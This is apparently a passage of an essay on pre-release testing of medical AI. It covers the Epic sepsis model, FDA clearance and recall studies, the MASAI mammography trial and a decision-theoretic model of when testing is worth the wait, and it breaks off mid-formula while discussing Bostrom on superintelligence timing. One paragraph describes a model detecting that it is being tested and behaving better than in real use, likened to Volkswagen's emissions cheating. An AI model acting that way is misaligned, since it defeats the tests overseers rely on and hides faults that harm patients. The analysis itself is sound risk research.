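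## What testing has caught in medical AI

The triage tool's hidden fault is invented, but hospitals have bought AI tools with real faults. These cases show roughly what a test can find, how long it takes and what patients go without in the meantime.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 the records company Epic released a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis and alerted staff when the score was high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The main measure was the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. Epic's model got 0.63, much worse than the company had reported. At the alert setting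 the researchers used, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026).

Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, but had used billing codes to identify which patients had sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes are too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected what doctors already knew.

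Epic could have found all this before 2018 without waiting for new patients. The Michigan researchers used ordinary hospital records and a clinical definition of sepsis, and the same check would have worked on older records. A hospital that wants fresh data can run a model silently, calculating the scores without showing them to staff, and two months may be enough. In a later study of Epic's second model, Emory Healthcare's six hospitals supplied 54,420 encounters in two months, including 1,880 cases of sepsis, which was enough data to place the AUC between 0.90 and 0.91.

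A two-month wait for the first model would have harmed some patients if its alerts were any use. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, only 7% of patients with sepsis were missed by a clinician but identified by the model. That is about 190 patients at Michigan over ten and a half months, or 36 in two months. In the later study, 7.2% of Michigan's sepsis patients died in hospital, which suggests two or three deaths among the 36. If alerts would have prevented a fifth of those deaths (a guess, and probably a generous one), the wait would have caused about one death for every two hospitals of Michigan's size. Over hundreds of hospitals that could mean dozens of deaths, which is a good reason to test on old records where possible.

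The harm from a model's errors is harder to count. A missed case hurts a patient only if staff are reassured by the lack of an alert, and a false alert hurts one only if it draws staff away from someone who needs them. Neither study measured how often either happened, so the evidence shows that the first model performed poorly but doesn't show that it killed people.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. The new version still raised many false alarms, and staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis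 in the next 12 hours.

As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version of the model. This is further evidence against the idea that mistaken releases soon get corrected. Release also made the model harder to test. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently, side by side, but the hospitals had come to depend on the model.

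### Devices cleared without a clinical study

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This doesn't require a trial on patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public documents for 903 devices. Companies reported a clinical study for 56% of them, said they had done none for 24%, and gave no information for the rest. Only 12 of the studies were randomised.

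An earlier count, reported by MedTech Dive, found no clinical validation data for 226 of 521 devices. Companies may still have used patient data to build those devices, since a company can train a model on thousands of scans and publish nothing about how well it works on new patients.

Evidence about whether patients end up healthier is much rarer. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of 1,357 devices to registered trials, and only three to a trial that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. They used an automated search for device names and the trial numbers in FDA summaries, so they may have missed some trials, but such evidence would still be rare unless they had missed hundreds.

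*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 devices, some of them several times. Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without clinical validation as for devices with it, after adjustment for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty.

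*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker link between a lack of clinical studies and recalls. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices with no clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But recalls were also far more common for devices that combined software with hardware (12.1%) than for software alone (2.1%), so some recalls may have had nothing to do with AI. After adjusting for this and other differences, the researchers estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and a 3.7% chance with one, and the margins of error overlapped heavily.

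The second study gives a rough idea of what more testing might achieve. It covered 218 devices with no clinical study, and companies recalled 17 of them. If clinical studies would have cut the recall rate to 2.6%, testing all 218 devices would have avoided about 11 recalls, or about four if the adjusted figures are more accurate. That is a small benefit from 218 studies unless the faults behind the recalls were serious, and neither study shows how many patients those faults hurt.

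However, testing need not cause a long delay. Among recalled devices, Lee and colleagues counted an average of 3.4 recalls each for those without validation, 1.9 for those validated on existing data, and 2.0 for those tested in prospective trials, which follow new patients. The numbers are small, and companies that test their products carefully may also build them better, but the data don't suggest that the slower prospective trials prevented more recalls than the quicker studies of existing data.

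### What the Swedish breast-screening trial cost and yielded

The Swedish mammogram trial described earlier, MASAI, is the best example of a good tool passing a long test. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. Detected cancers rose 29%, but that didn't rule out the possibility that the AI was sending difficult scans to a single reader. If it was, some women would have received a false all-clear and found a lump months later.

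Interval cancers are cancers that appear between screening rounds. To count them, the researchers had to follow women for up to two years after their scans. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers, which they narrowly did. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it.

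The trial of AI-supported mammography screening lasted nearly five years from the first enrolment to the final paper. The control group had 52,872 women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, so about 74 women in the control group probably had a cancer that AI-supported screening would have caught. Doctors would find many of these cancers at the next screening, and a few might never have caused trouble. The best estimate is that screening without AI led to 11 more interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) in the control group, with a margin of error from 17 fewer to 33 more.

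Women outside the trial also waited, and there were far more of them. On the trial's central figures, a national programme that screens a million women a year and waited until January 2026 to use AI would have had about 1,000 more interval cancers than if it had used AI from the start. If one in ten of those women died because of the later diagnosis, the wait would have led to 100 deaths. The one-in-ten rate is invented, because MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

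In return, the trial ruled out a harm that hospitals would have struggled to notice. If the AI had raised interval cancers by 20%, the same programme would have had about 350 more a year for as long as it used the tool. Doctors could not have told which ones the AI had missed, because interval cancers also occur without it. The trial was worth running because in 2021 nobody could rule out such an increase.

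Some screening programmes could adopt AI before the last paper came out. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which AI-supported screening found at least as many cancers as screening without AI, with no more false positives. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes Germany's use of AI in its national programme, which had meanwhile begun. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two non-randomised studies that found detection gains of 17% and 18%. A programme that adopted AI on this evidence would have helped its patients sooner, but at the risk of an increase in interval cancers that only longer follow-up could rule out.

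### Language models and the people who use them

Mammography AI does one narrow job. For open-ended diagnosis, Sánchez found only one randomised trial that met the review's criteria. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. Current models are far better than GPT-4, but a better model may not help doctors who gained little from one that already outscored them.

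A field study in Kenya was more encouraging. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians used an OpenAI model that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. They made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. The study, which OpenAI helped run, did not clearly show that fewer errors improved patients' health, since patients in the two groups reported similar outcomes.

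Members of the public may do worse with medical chatbots than doctors do. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people invented medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used their usual sources. These chatbots would have passed an exam-style test, but a trial with ordinary users revealed the problem. A company could run such a trial in a few weeks while people kept using the previous version.

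The best-documented injuries from consumer chatbots are single cases. In 2025 doctors in the United States described a 60-year-old man who had consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months and developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations. The doctors never saw his conversations, so nobody can be sure what the chatbot told him. That August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility but has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Testers can check for this before release by holding long conversations as well as short ones. Single cases can't show how common such harm is, or how many people a chatbot has helped.

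### What tests before release miss

A tool that works in one hospital may do badly in the next. Outside tests of Epic's first sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where patients were sicker, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other serious illness. Wong and colleagues found that the second version varied less but still needed different settings in different hospitals.

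| Health system | Months of data | AUC | Alert score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4 | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 17 | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 2 | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 13 | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Even extensive testing at Emory would not have revealed this. A short check at each hospital would catch this kind of shortfall and delay the tool only at that hospital.

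Clinicians also change how they work once they have a tool. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8% of patients when AI supported the colonoscopy, compared with 40.4% when it didn't. In another study, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had got used to such a tool. Sánchez, who describes both studies, treats the second result only as a warning sign, because a before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes. If the loss of skill is real, a trial before release would miss it, because it takes months of routine use to develop. Patients would suffer only when the AI was switched off or unavailable.

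Detecting rare failures requires testing on many patients. If a test on n patients finds no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). A trial with 500 patients therefore cannot rule out a failure that affects one patient in 170. Only nine of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found had more than 500 patients.

Suppose a fault in the triage tool kills one patient in 5,000, or 2,000 in 10 million. A test on 500 patients would have about a 10% chance of including even one such case. Eight weeks of silent running in a hospital group the size of Emory's would include about ten. Researchers would still have to spot them by comparing the tool's rankings with what happened to each patient. They could do that for a fault that affects common heart conditions, but only monitoring after release is likely to catch one that affects a disease the hospitals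 see twice a year.

### What the FDA asks for

Some medical software needs no FDA clearance. In 2016 Congress exempted programs that advise health professionals, provided they do not analyse medical images or signals and the professional can review the reasons for the advice. The USC Schaeffer Center describes these conditions and criticises 2022 guidance in which the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly. The FDA had said that software did not qualify if it gave a single recommendation instead of several options, because people tend to rely too heavily on what a machine suggests.

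The FDA relaxed this rule in January 2026 in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". A day later, the agency also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*.

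The worry behind the old rule was reasonable. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice from a language model misled even doctors who had been trained to use AI critically. But the USC Schaeffer Center points out that if developers hold back specialised software to avoid review, doctors may turn to general chatbots, which a majority of physicians in one survey already used for clinical decisions. A rule that keeps out a moderately safe tool can therefore lead doctors to treat patients with the help of a less suitable one.

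The rules for devices built on generative AI are still unsettled. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how to assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. It proposes judging a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but warns that a badly designed framework could delay useful tools. The FDA has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and has made AI a priority for new guidance in its 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

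Two Massachusetts General Hospital doctors argue in RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* that the FDA is already too slow. They cite a review in which 97% of AI devices for eye disease were available in the European Union and only 8% in the United States. A skin-cancer device reached Europe and Australia three years before the United States. Harrison.ai's chest X-ray tool can report 124 findings abroad but only five in the United States, and the FDA rejected the company's petition for a different route to market. The doctors disclose that they know Harrison.ai through board service and joint research.

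As with the drug lag, these figures show that patients wait but not how much they lose by waiting. The complaint about delay is compatible with the finding that many cleared devices have no clinical study, because a review can hold a tool back for months without establishing whether it helps patients. Researchers could test whether the chest X-ray tool helps, without making anyone wait longer, by comparing patients at foreign hospitals that use all 124 findings with patients at similar hospitals that don't.

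## Deciding when enough testing has been done

A developer that accepts a duty to test still has to know when to stop. In *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, Holly Smith (2014) rejected a freestanding duty to gather more evidence whenever we are uncertain, because it would apply even if the evidence took ten years to collect or was unreliable. A derivative duty, which serves our other duties as the first section described, is more plausible. Swenson compares it to a promise to meet someone at the airport at 9:30, which creates a duty to leave home by 8:45.

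Smith argued that theories of duty on which what we must do depends on what we believe cannot support even a derivative duty to investigate. Her example is Claire, a manager who has to lay off either Max or Mina. Justice requires her to lay off the less productive employee or, if she doesn't know who that is, the newer one, Max. So Claire can do her duty without investigating, by laying off Max. If she investigates, she only acquires a different duty and fulfills that instead, and Smith saw nothing to gain from this. Similarly, suppose Devon could promise one friend to feed a cat or another to feed a goldfish, and each friend could easily find someone else. The promise to feed the cat would be weightier, but that gives him no reason to prefer it.

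Swenson replied that laying off Max in ignorance falls short of what justice ideally requires, so Claire would have something to regret. That seems true, but it doesn't help her decide how long to investigate. In *Duty and Ignorance*, Lee-Stronach gives a more useful answer by considering how confident Claire is, not only what she believes outright. If she chooses now, she has about a 50% chance of laying off the wrong person. If she first does a 99% accurate investigation, the chance falls to 1%. She can ask whether that improvement is worth a day's delay.

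### When a test is worth the wait

Decision theorists define the value of information as how much better a decision is expected to turn out if a test comes first. A test has this value only if at least one possible result would change the decision. If a company would release a triage tool whatever an eight-week test found, the test would make patients wait without improving the decision.

Suppose the company will release the tool today if it doesn't test, and will hold it back if a test finds a fault. Its decision depends on seven numbers:

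- p, the chance that the tool has the fault
- s, the share of such faults that the test catches
- H, the deaths a faulty tool would cause, minus any lives it would save
- c, the lives lost in each week of waiting for a sound tool
- t, the length of the test in weeks
- f, the chance that the test raises a false alarm about a sound tool
- K, the lives lost because of a false alarm

If the tool is faulty, the test prevents H deaths whenever it catches the fault. On average that saves p × s × H lives. If the tool is sound, the test can only do harm. Patients go without the tool for t weeks, and sometimes for longer because of a false alarm, so the average loss is (1 − p) × (c × t + f × K). The test is worth running if

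p × s × H > (1 − p) × (c × t + f × K).

For the triage tool, p is 0.1, H is 2,000, c is 10 and t is 8. Suppose f is 0.05 and K is 100, as it would be if engineers spent ten more weeks looking for a fault that wasn't there. The right-hand side is then 0.9 × (80 + 5), or 76.5 lives, so a test is worth running if it catches more than about 38% of faults. A test that catches 60% saves 120 lives on average, while one that catches 30% saves only 60.

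If the test is certain to find the fault, as earlier sections assumed, a wait of up to 22 weeks is justified. If it catches 60% of faults and sometimes raises a false alarm, the longest justified wait falls to just under 13 weeks. Low uptake still doesn't change this limit, because K shrinks along with H and c.

The next table gives the share of faults an eight-week test must catch to be worth running.

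| Chance of a fault | Fault causes 1,000 deaths | Fault causes 2,000 deaths | Fault causes 8,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Not worth running | Not worth running | 52% |
| 5% | Not worth running | 81% | 20% |
| 10% | 77% | 38% | 10% |

"Not worth running" means that even a perfect test would lose more lives through delay than it saved. If the fault would cause 2,000 deaths, the test is not worth running when the chance of a fault is below about 4%. But a shorter test may still be worth running. With a 2% chance of a fault, a one-week test that catches 60% of faults saves 24 lives on average and loses about 15 to the delay. When a fault is unlikely, the company should look for quick tests before it gives up on testing.

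Anyone who thinks a death from releasing counts for more than one from waiting can multiply H by the weight k from the earlier section. The test that catches 30% of faults then passes if k is about 1.3 or more.

The formula also assumes that releasing the tool untested is better than never releasing it. If a sound tool would save 1,040 lives over two years, at 10 a week, that assumption holds as long as the chance of a fault is below about 34%. At 40%, an untested release would save 624 lives on average but cause 800 deaths, so without a test the company should abandon the tool. Using the test that catches 60% of faults makes release worthwhile. It saves a net total of about 253 lives on average, even after accounting for the eight-week wait and the faults the test misses.

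### Stopping after a clean result

A developer can apply the condition again after each test. Suppose the test that catches 60% of faults finds nothing. A faulty tool had a 40% chance of passing and a sound one 95%, so the chance of a fault falls from 10% to about 4.5%. Another eight-week test that caught 60% of the remaining faults would save 54 lives on average but lose 81. The developer should release the tool unless it can run the second test in about five weeks or less.

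On the value-of-information approach, the company has done enough testing when the next test would lose more lives than it saved, even if there is still about a one in 22 chance of a fault. The next section describes Nick Bostrom's model of the same problem for a system that might kill everyone.

If the company has a one-week test and an eight-week test, it should usually start with the short one. A clean result may make the long test unnecessary, and a fault may show up before patients have waited long. If the company has enough staff, it can also run both at once, so that patients wait eight weeks instead of nine.

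### Where to set the pass mark

Few tests give a plain yes or no, so somebody has to decide how bad a result must be to count as a failure. A stricter pass mark catches more faults but causes more false alarms. On the triage tool's figures, each extra percentage point of faults caught saves 2 lives on average, and each extra percentage point of false alarms loses 0.9. If the company could catch 70% of faults instead of 60% by accepting false alarms 15% of the time instead of 5%, it would save 20 lives and lose 9.

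Drug regulators usually hold trials for every disease to the same standard, under which an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked what that limit should be to minimize harm to patients. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in an earlier working paper of the same title.

They scored harm to each patient from 0, meaning no loss of health, to 1, meaning death. They used 0.07, the average severity of harm from medical treatment in the United States, for mistakenly approving a useless drug with side effects. For mistakenly rejecting a drug that works, they used the severity of the disease under existing treatment, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. Rejecting a drug that works is therefore about ten times as bad as approving a useless one when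 the disease is pancreatic cancer, and somewhat less bad when it is prostate cancer.

They also counted harm during the trial. Some volunteers take a drug that doesn't work, and if the drug does work, every extra volunteer makes all other patients wait a little longer for it. They assumed a 50% chance that the drug works and then searched for the trial size and pass mark that gave the lowest expected harm.

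| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The figures in the table are from the working paper. The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. People with advanced pancreatic cancer have little to lose from a useless drug but a lot to lose if a good one never reaches them, so their trials should be smaller and more lenient. For prostate cancer, the usual 2.5% is too lenient, because existing treatments work fairly well and millions of men would bear the side effects.

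The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. Montazerhodjat and Lo count the harm of rejecting a drug as the whole burden of the disease for each patient, as if the drug would have been a cure. That makes 27.9% too lenient for a drug that adds a few months of life. The result also depends heavily on the assumed chance that a drug works. For a pancreatic cancer drug, raising that chance from 50% to 60% raises the best figure from 27.9% to 51.2%.

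A single approval threshold cannot suit every disease, nor can one suit every AI system. An AI tool for a condition that doctors already treat well should face a stricter test than one for patients who have no other option, even if both tools are equally likely to be faulty.

### The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials

American regulators are becoming more open to this way of thinking. In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian methods, in which researchers start with a prior, based on earlier evidence, and update it as results come in. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, these methods had previously played only a limited role in the main trials of new drugs.

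Under the FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian clinical trials, the agency no longer insists on controlling the rate at which useless drugs pass if a company brings substantial prior evidence. The company may instead propose a standard of success based on risks and benefits. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek call this a major break from the past in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that the draft mentions "decision-theoretic approaches", which include Montazerhodjat and Lo's method. The guidance is not yet final, and it covers drugs and biological products, not software.

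Earlier evidence can also make a new test unnecessary. In February 2026 an FDA official refused to review Moderna's flu vaccine because the company had not compared it with high-dose vaccines in older adults. The agency reversed the decision a week later. Gelman and colleagues point out that flu vaccines are among the most studied treatments, so researchers could have combined the existing trials to estimate the risks and benefits for older people without running a new one. A developer that has already tested three similar triage tools could likewise combine those results to estimate the risks and benefits of a new tool.

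A company might choose a prior that suits it. According to a summary of the FDA's guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), companies should specify and justify the prior in advance and explain how it affects the results. Gelman and colleagues add that outside readers should be able to check its influence themselves. Developers should treat p the same way, because a company that puts the chance of a fault in the triage tool at 3% rules out the eight-week test before collecting any evidence.

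### When nobody knows the chance of a fault

Nobody can look up p for a new AI system, but the company may not need an exact figure. If the test catches 60% of faults, it is worth running whenever p is above about 6.6%, so the safety team only has to decide whether p exceeds that.

Past recalls give a rough starting point for estimating p. Companies had recalled 60 of the 950 AI medical devices in a study described earlier, or 6.3%. Most of those faults were presumably much less deadly than the one in the example, which kills 2,000 people, so the recall rate may overestimate p. But recalls include only the faults that somebody noticed, which suggests a higher p.

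The team may conclude only that p is between 2% and 20%. Lee-Stronach allows for this by letting people hold a range of probabilities. An option is then wrong only if some alternative is clearly better. For the triage tool, testing is better at the top of the range and releasing is better at the bottom, so both are permissible. This doesn't tell the company which to choose, but it is more honest than using the midpoint of 11% and reporting that the calculation favours a test.

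Sometimes the team can narrow the range quickly, for example by spending three days going through old hospital records to see how often similar tools had misjudged heart patients. That review would itself count as a test, and a very good one if it moved the estimate to one side of 6.6%.

### Tests that find less than they should

The share of faults a test catches, s, is easy to overestimate because testers know only about the faults they thought of. If a test catches 80% of the faults on the team's list, but the list covers half the faults the tool could have, the true share is 40%, which is barely enough to justify eight weeks.

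*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) describes a fault of this kind in an AI agent that interviews job candidates by video for micro1, a recruitment company. Reviewers watched recordings, filled in a checklist covering nine kinds of problem, such as interruptions and frozen video, and gave each interview an overall mark out of ten. In the early summer of 2026, the average mark for a version still in testing fell from 8.5 to 3.9, while the checklist scores hardly changed. The reviewers had noticed a problem that the checklist didn't cover. It never reached real candidates, although the records don't show whether the reviews were the reason. A question as vague as "how good was this overall?" can evidently be worth including in a technical test.

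The reviewers were another source of error. Two of them differed by 0.79 standard deviations in their checklist scores for the same batches of interviews. When the stricter one joined in May, the average scores stopped rising, although the agent was improving. A company that changes its testers halfway through can conclude that its product has become worse or been fixed when only the strictness of the scoring has changed.

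A general-purpose model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Similarly, before 2015, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and made the cars run more cleanly during them. If a faulty model behaves well in half the tests that would otherwise have exposed it, a test that should catch 60% of faults catches 30%. For the triage tool, that drop is enough to turn a worthwhile test into a harmful one. Running more tests of the same kind would not help much, so developers do better to make the test resemble real use, as the silent running described in the previous section does.

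### Findings that nobody acts on

Testing also has no value if nobody can fix the faults it finds, as Zhang and Esposito show with a simple model. At micro1, reviewers produced new findings about every two weeks, but the company made only three changes in five months to the version that candidates met. After the first change, in April, the share of interviews with a critical failure rose to a peak of 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% by August.

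Zhang and Esposito take this as a sign that the company lacked repairs more than it lacked information. They admit that saving up changes for a few large updates would have produced the same pattern. They also had no comparison group that went without evaluation, so they can't say how much of the later improvement came from the reviews.

A developer that has not yet released its product is in a better position, because it can respond to a finding by not releasing. The test keeps its value as long as that is a real option. The FDA reviewers who warned about Posicor and Duract had little chance of stopping the drugs, and their superiors approved them anyway. A company with a fixed launch date and no engineers free to make repairs should set s close to zero, however good its testers are. It would help patients more by hiring engineers or moving the date. A later section takes up Amodei's question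 of what developers would use extra time for.

Findings also go out of date. The interviewing agent's performance shifted even between the company's recorded updates, perhaps because a supplier had changed the underlying model or because different people were applying for jobs. Zhang and Esposito estimate that about five weeks after its last review, the company could no longer have told whether performance had changed as much as it did with the biggest update. The estimate is very imprecise (1 to 21 weeks) and covers only one product. But if the triage tool changes as quickly, some findings from the first week of an eight-week test may no longer be true in the last. Freezing the version under test and releasing exactly that version can avoid part of this problem.

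### Whether totals settle what patients are owed

All these calculations add up deaths regardless of who dies. Suppose the triage tool's fault would kill only heart patients, and that they would receive a tenth of its benefits. The eight-week test that catches 30% of faults would save 60 heart patients on average, but about 8 would die because of the delay, for a net gain of 52 lives. The delay would also lead to 69 deaths among everyone else. Overall, the test would lose more lives than it saved, so the formula favours releasing the tool without it.

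As an earlier section noted, heart patients have no reason to agree to this. If they have a right not to face such a risk, it doesn't seem to matter that the other patients gain more than the heart patients lose.

Lee-Stronach replies that people who believe in such rights can still use the calculation. They can treat an outcome in which the company violates someone's right as worse than one with the same number of deaths and no violation. They can also give extra weight to the worst possibilities, or let some duties take absolute priority over others. Lee-Stronach grants that believers in duties have reasons to reject parts of standard decision theory, as Sergio Tenenbaum and others have argued, but points out that nobody has shown that every version of the theory is incompatible with duties.

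This reply counters the claim that rights and expected totals cannot be combined. It doesn't establish how much a right should weigh, and whether to run the test depends on that weight. The test should go ahead if a heart patient's death from the fault counts as 1.3 times as bad as a death from waiting, but not if the two count equally.

A more sceptical reply is that the difference does not matter to the people at risk. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that distinctions such as the one between doing and allowing harm are not important to potential victims in the right way. A heart patient killed by the tool and a stroke patient who died waiting for it have both lost their lives, and the distinction would be little comfort to either. This is a good reason not to let k grow very large, but a weaker reason to ignore who bears the risk, because the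 heart patients can still ask why they should be the ones to face it.

Once the company knows that the risk falls on heart patients, it may be able to avoid the dispute by testing the tool only on their old records. If that took one week and caught the same 30% of faults, the test would save 60 lives on average and the delay would lose about 14, so even someone who cared only about the total number of lives saved would want to run it.

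## When a mistaken release could not be undone

If the triage tool turns out to be faulty, hospitals can switch it off, so the 2,000 deaths in the example are the ones that happen before anyone notices the fault. Suppose these deaths come at 40 a week for 50 weeks. If nobody could switch the tool off for ten years, the same fault would kill about 20,800 people, and a test that was certain to find it would justify a wait of up to 231 weeks instead of 22.

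A developer that waits can still release its system later, when it knows more, but one that releases may lose the chance to stop. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value", and how much of it a release destroys depends on the product. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, but one that lets people download the model can't get the copies back. Even when withdrawal is possible, it can be slow, as it was with Epic's first sepsis model. Waiting also does irreversible harm when patients die during the delay, but a developer that has waited too long can usually still release.

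The extreme case is superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. Some researchers fear that if its goals conflicted with ours, nobody could switch it off and it might kill everyone. It might also cure most diseases, so we could lose a great deal by delaying it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written about both possibilities, stressing safety in 2003 and speed in 2026.

### Why safety can matter more than speed

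In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost for each second that humanity delays settling other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost per second. If computers could run simulated people, the loss would be about 10²⁹ per second.

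Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, even though this looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. Even if the stars' resources lasted only a billion years, raising the chance of ever using them by one percentage point would be worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years of delay. So anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should try above all to reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential.

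The argument depends on an impersonal view, which also counts the lives of people whose existence depends on what happens. A person-affecting view counts only benefits and harms to people who exist or will exist anyway. On that view, Bostrom wrote, sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each living person, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. Reducing the risk would be very important but wouldn't override everything else. And if some people alive today could live to enjoy far more advanced technology, it would have to arrive before they died, so someone with this view has to balance speed against safety. The 2026 paper is an attempt to work out that balance, so it doesn't contradict the earlier one.

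Even on the impersonal view, waiting has a downside, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs this danger against the one-off danger of a launch. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would reduce the risk of extinction by no more than another year of waiting would add to it. Suppose a launch today had a 20% chance of killing everyone, safety work cut the remaining launch risk by 5% each year, and other dangers had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. With these invented numbers, the world should wait about 46 years.

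### The surgery comparison

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. He compares humanity, deciding whether to build superintelligence, to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and these chances add up. The operation could kill the patient at once or give many more years of good health. The patient might also wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play is safe, whereas people without superintelligence still die of disease and old age.

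Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful launch would bring treatments that hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

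(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

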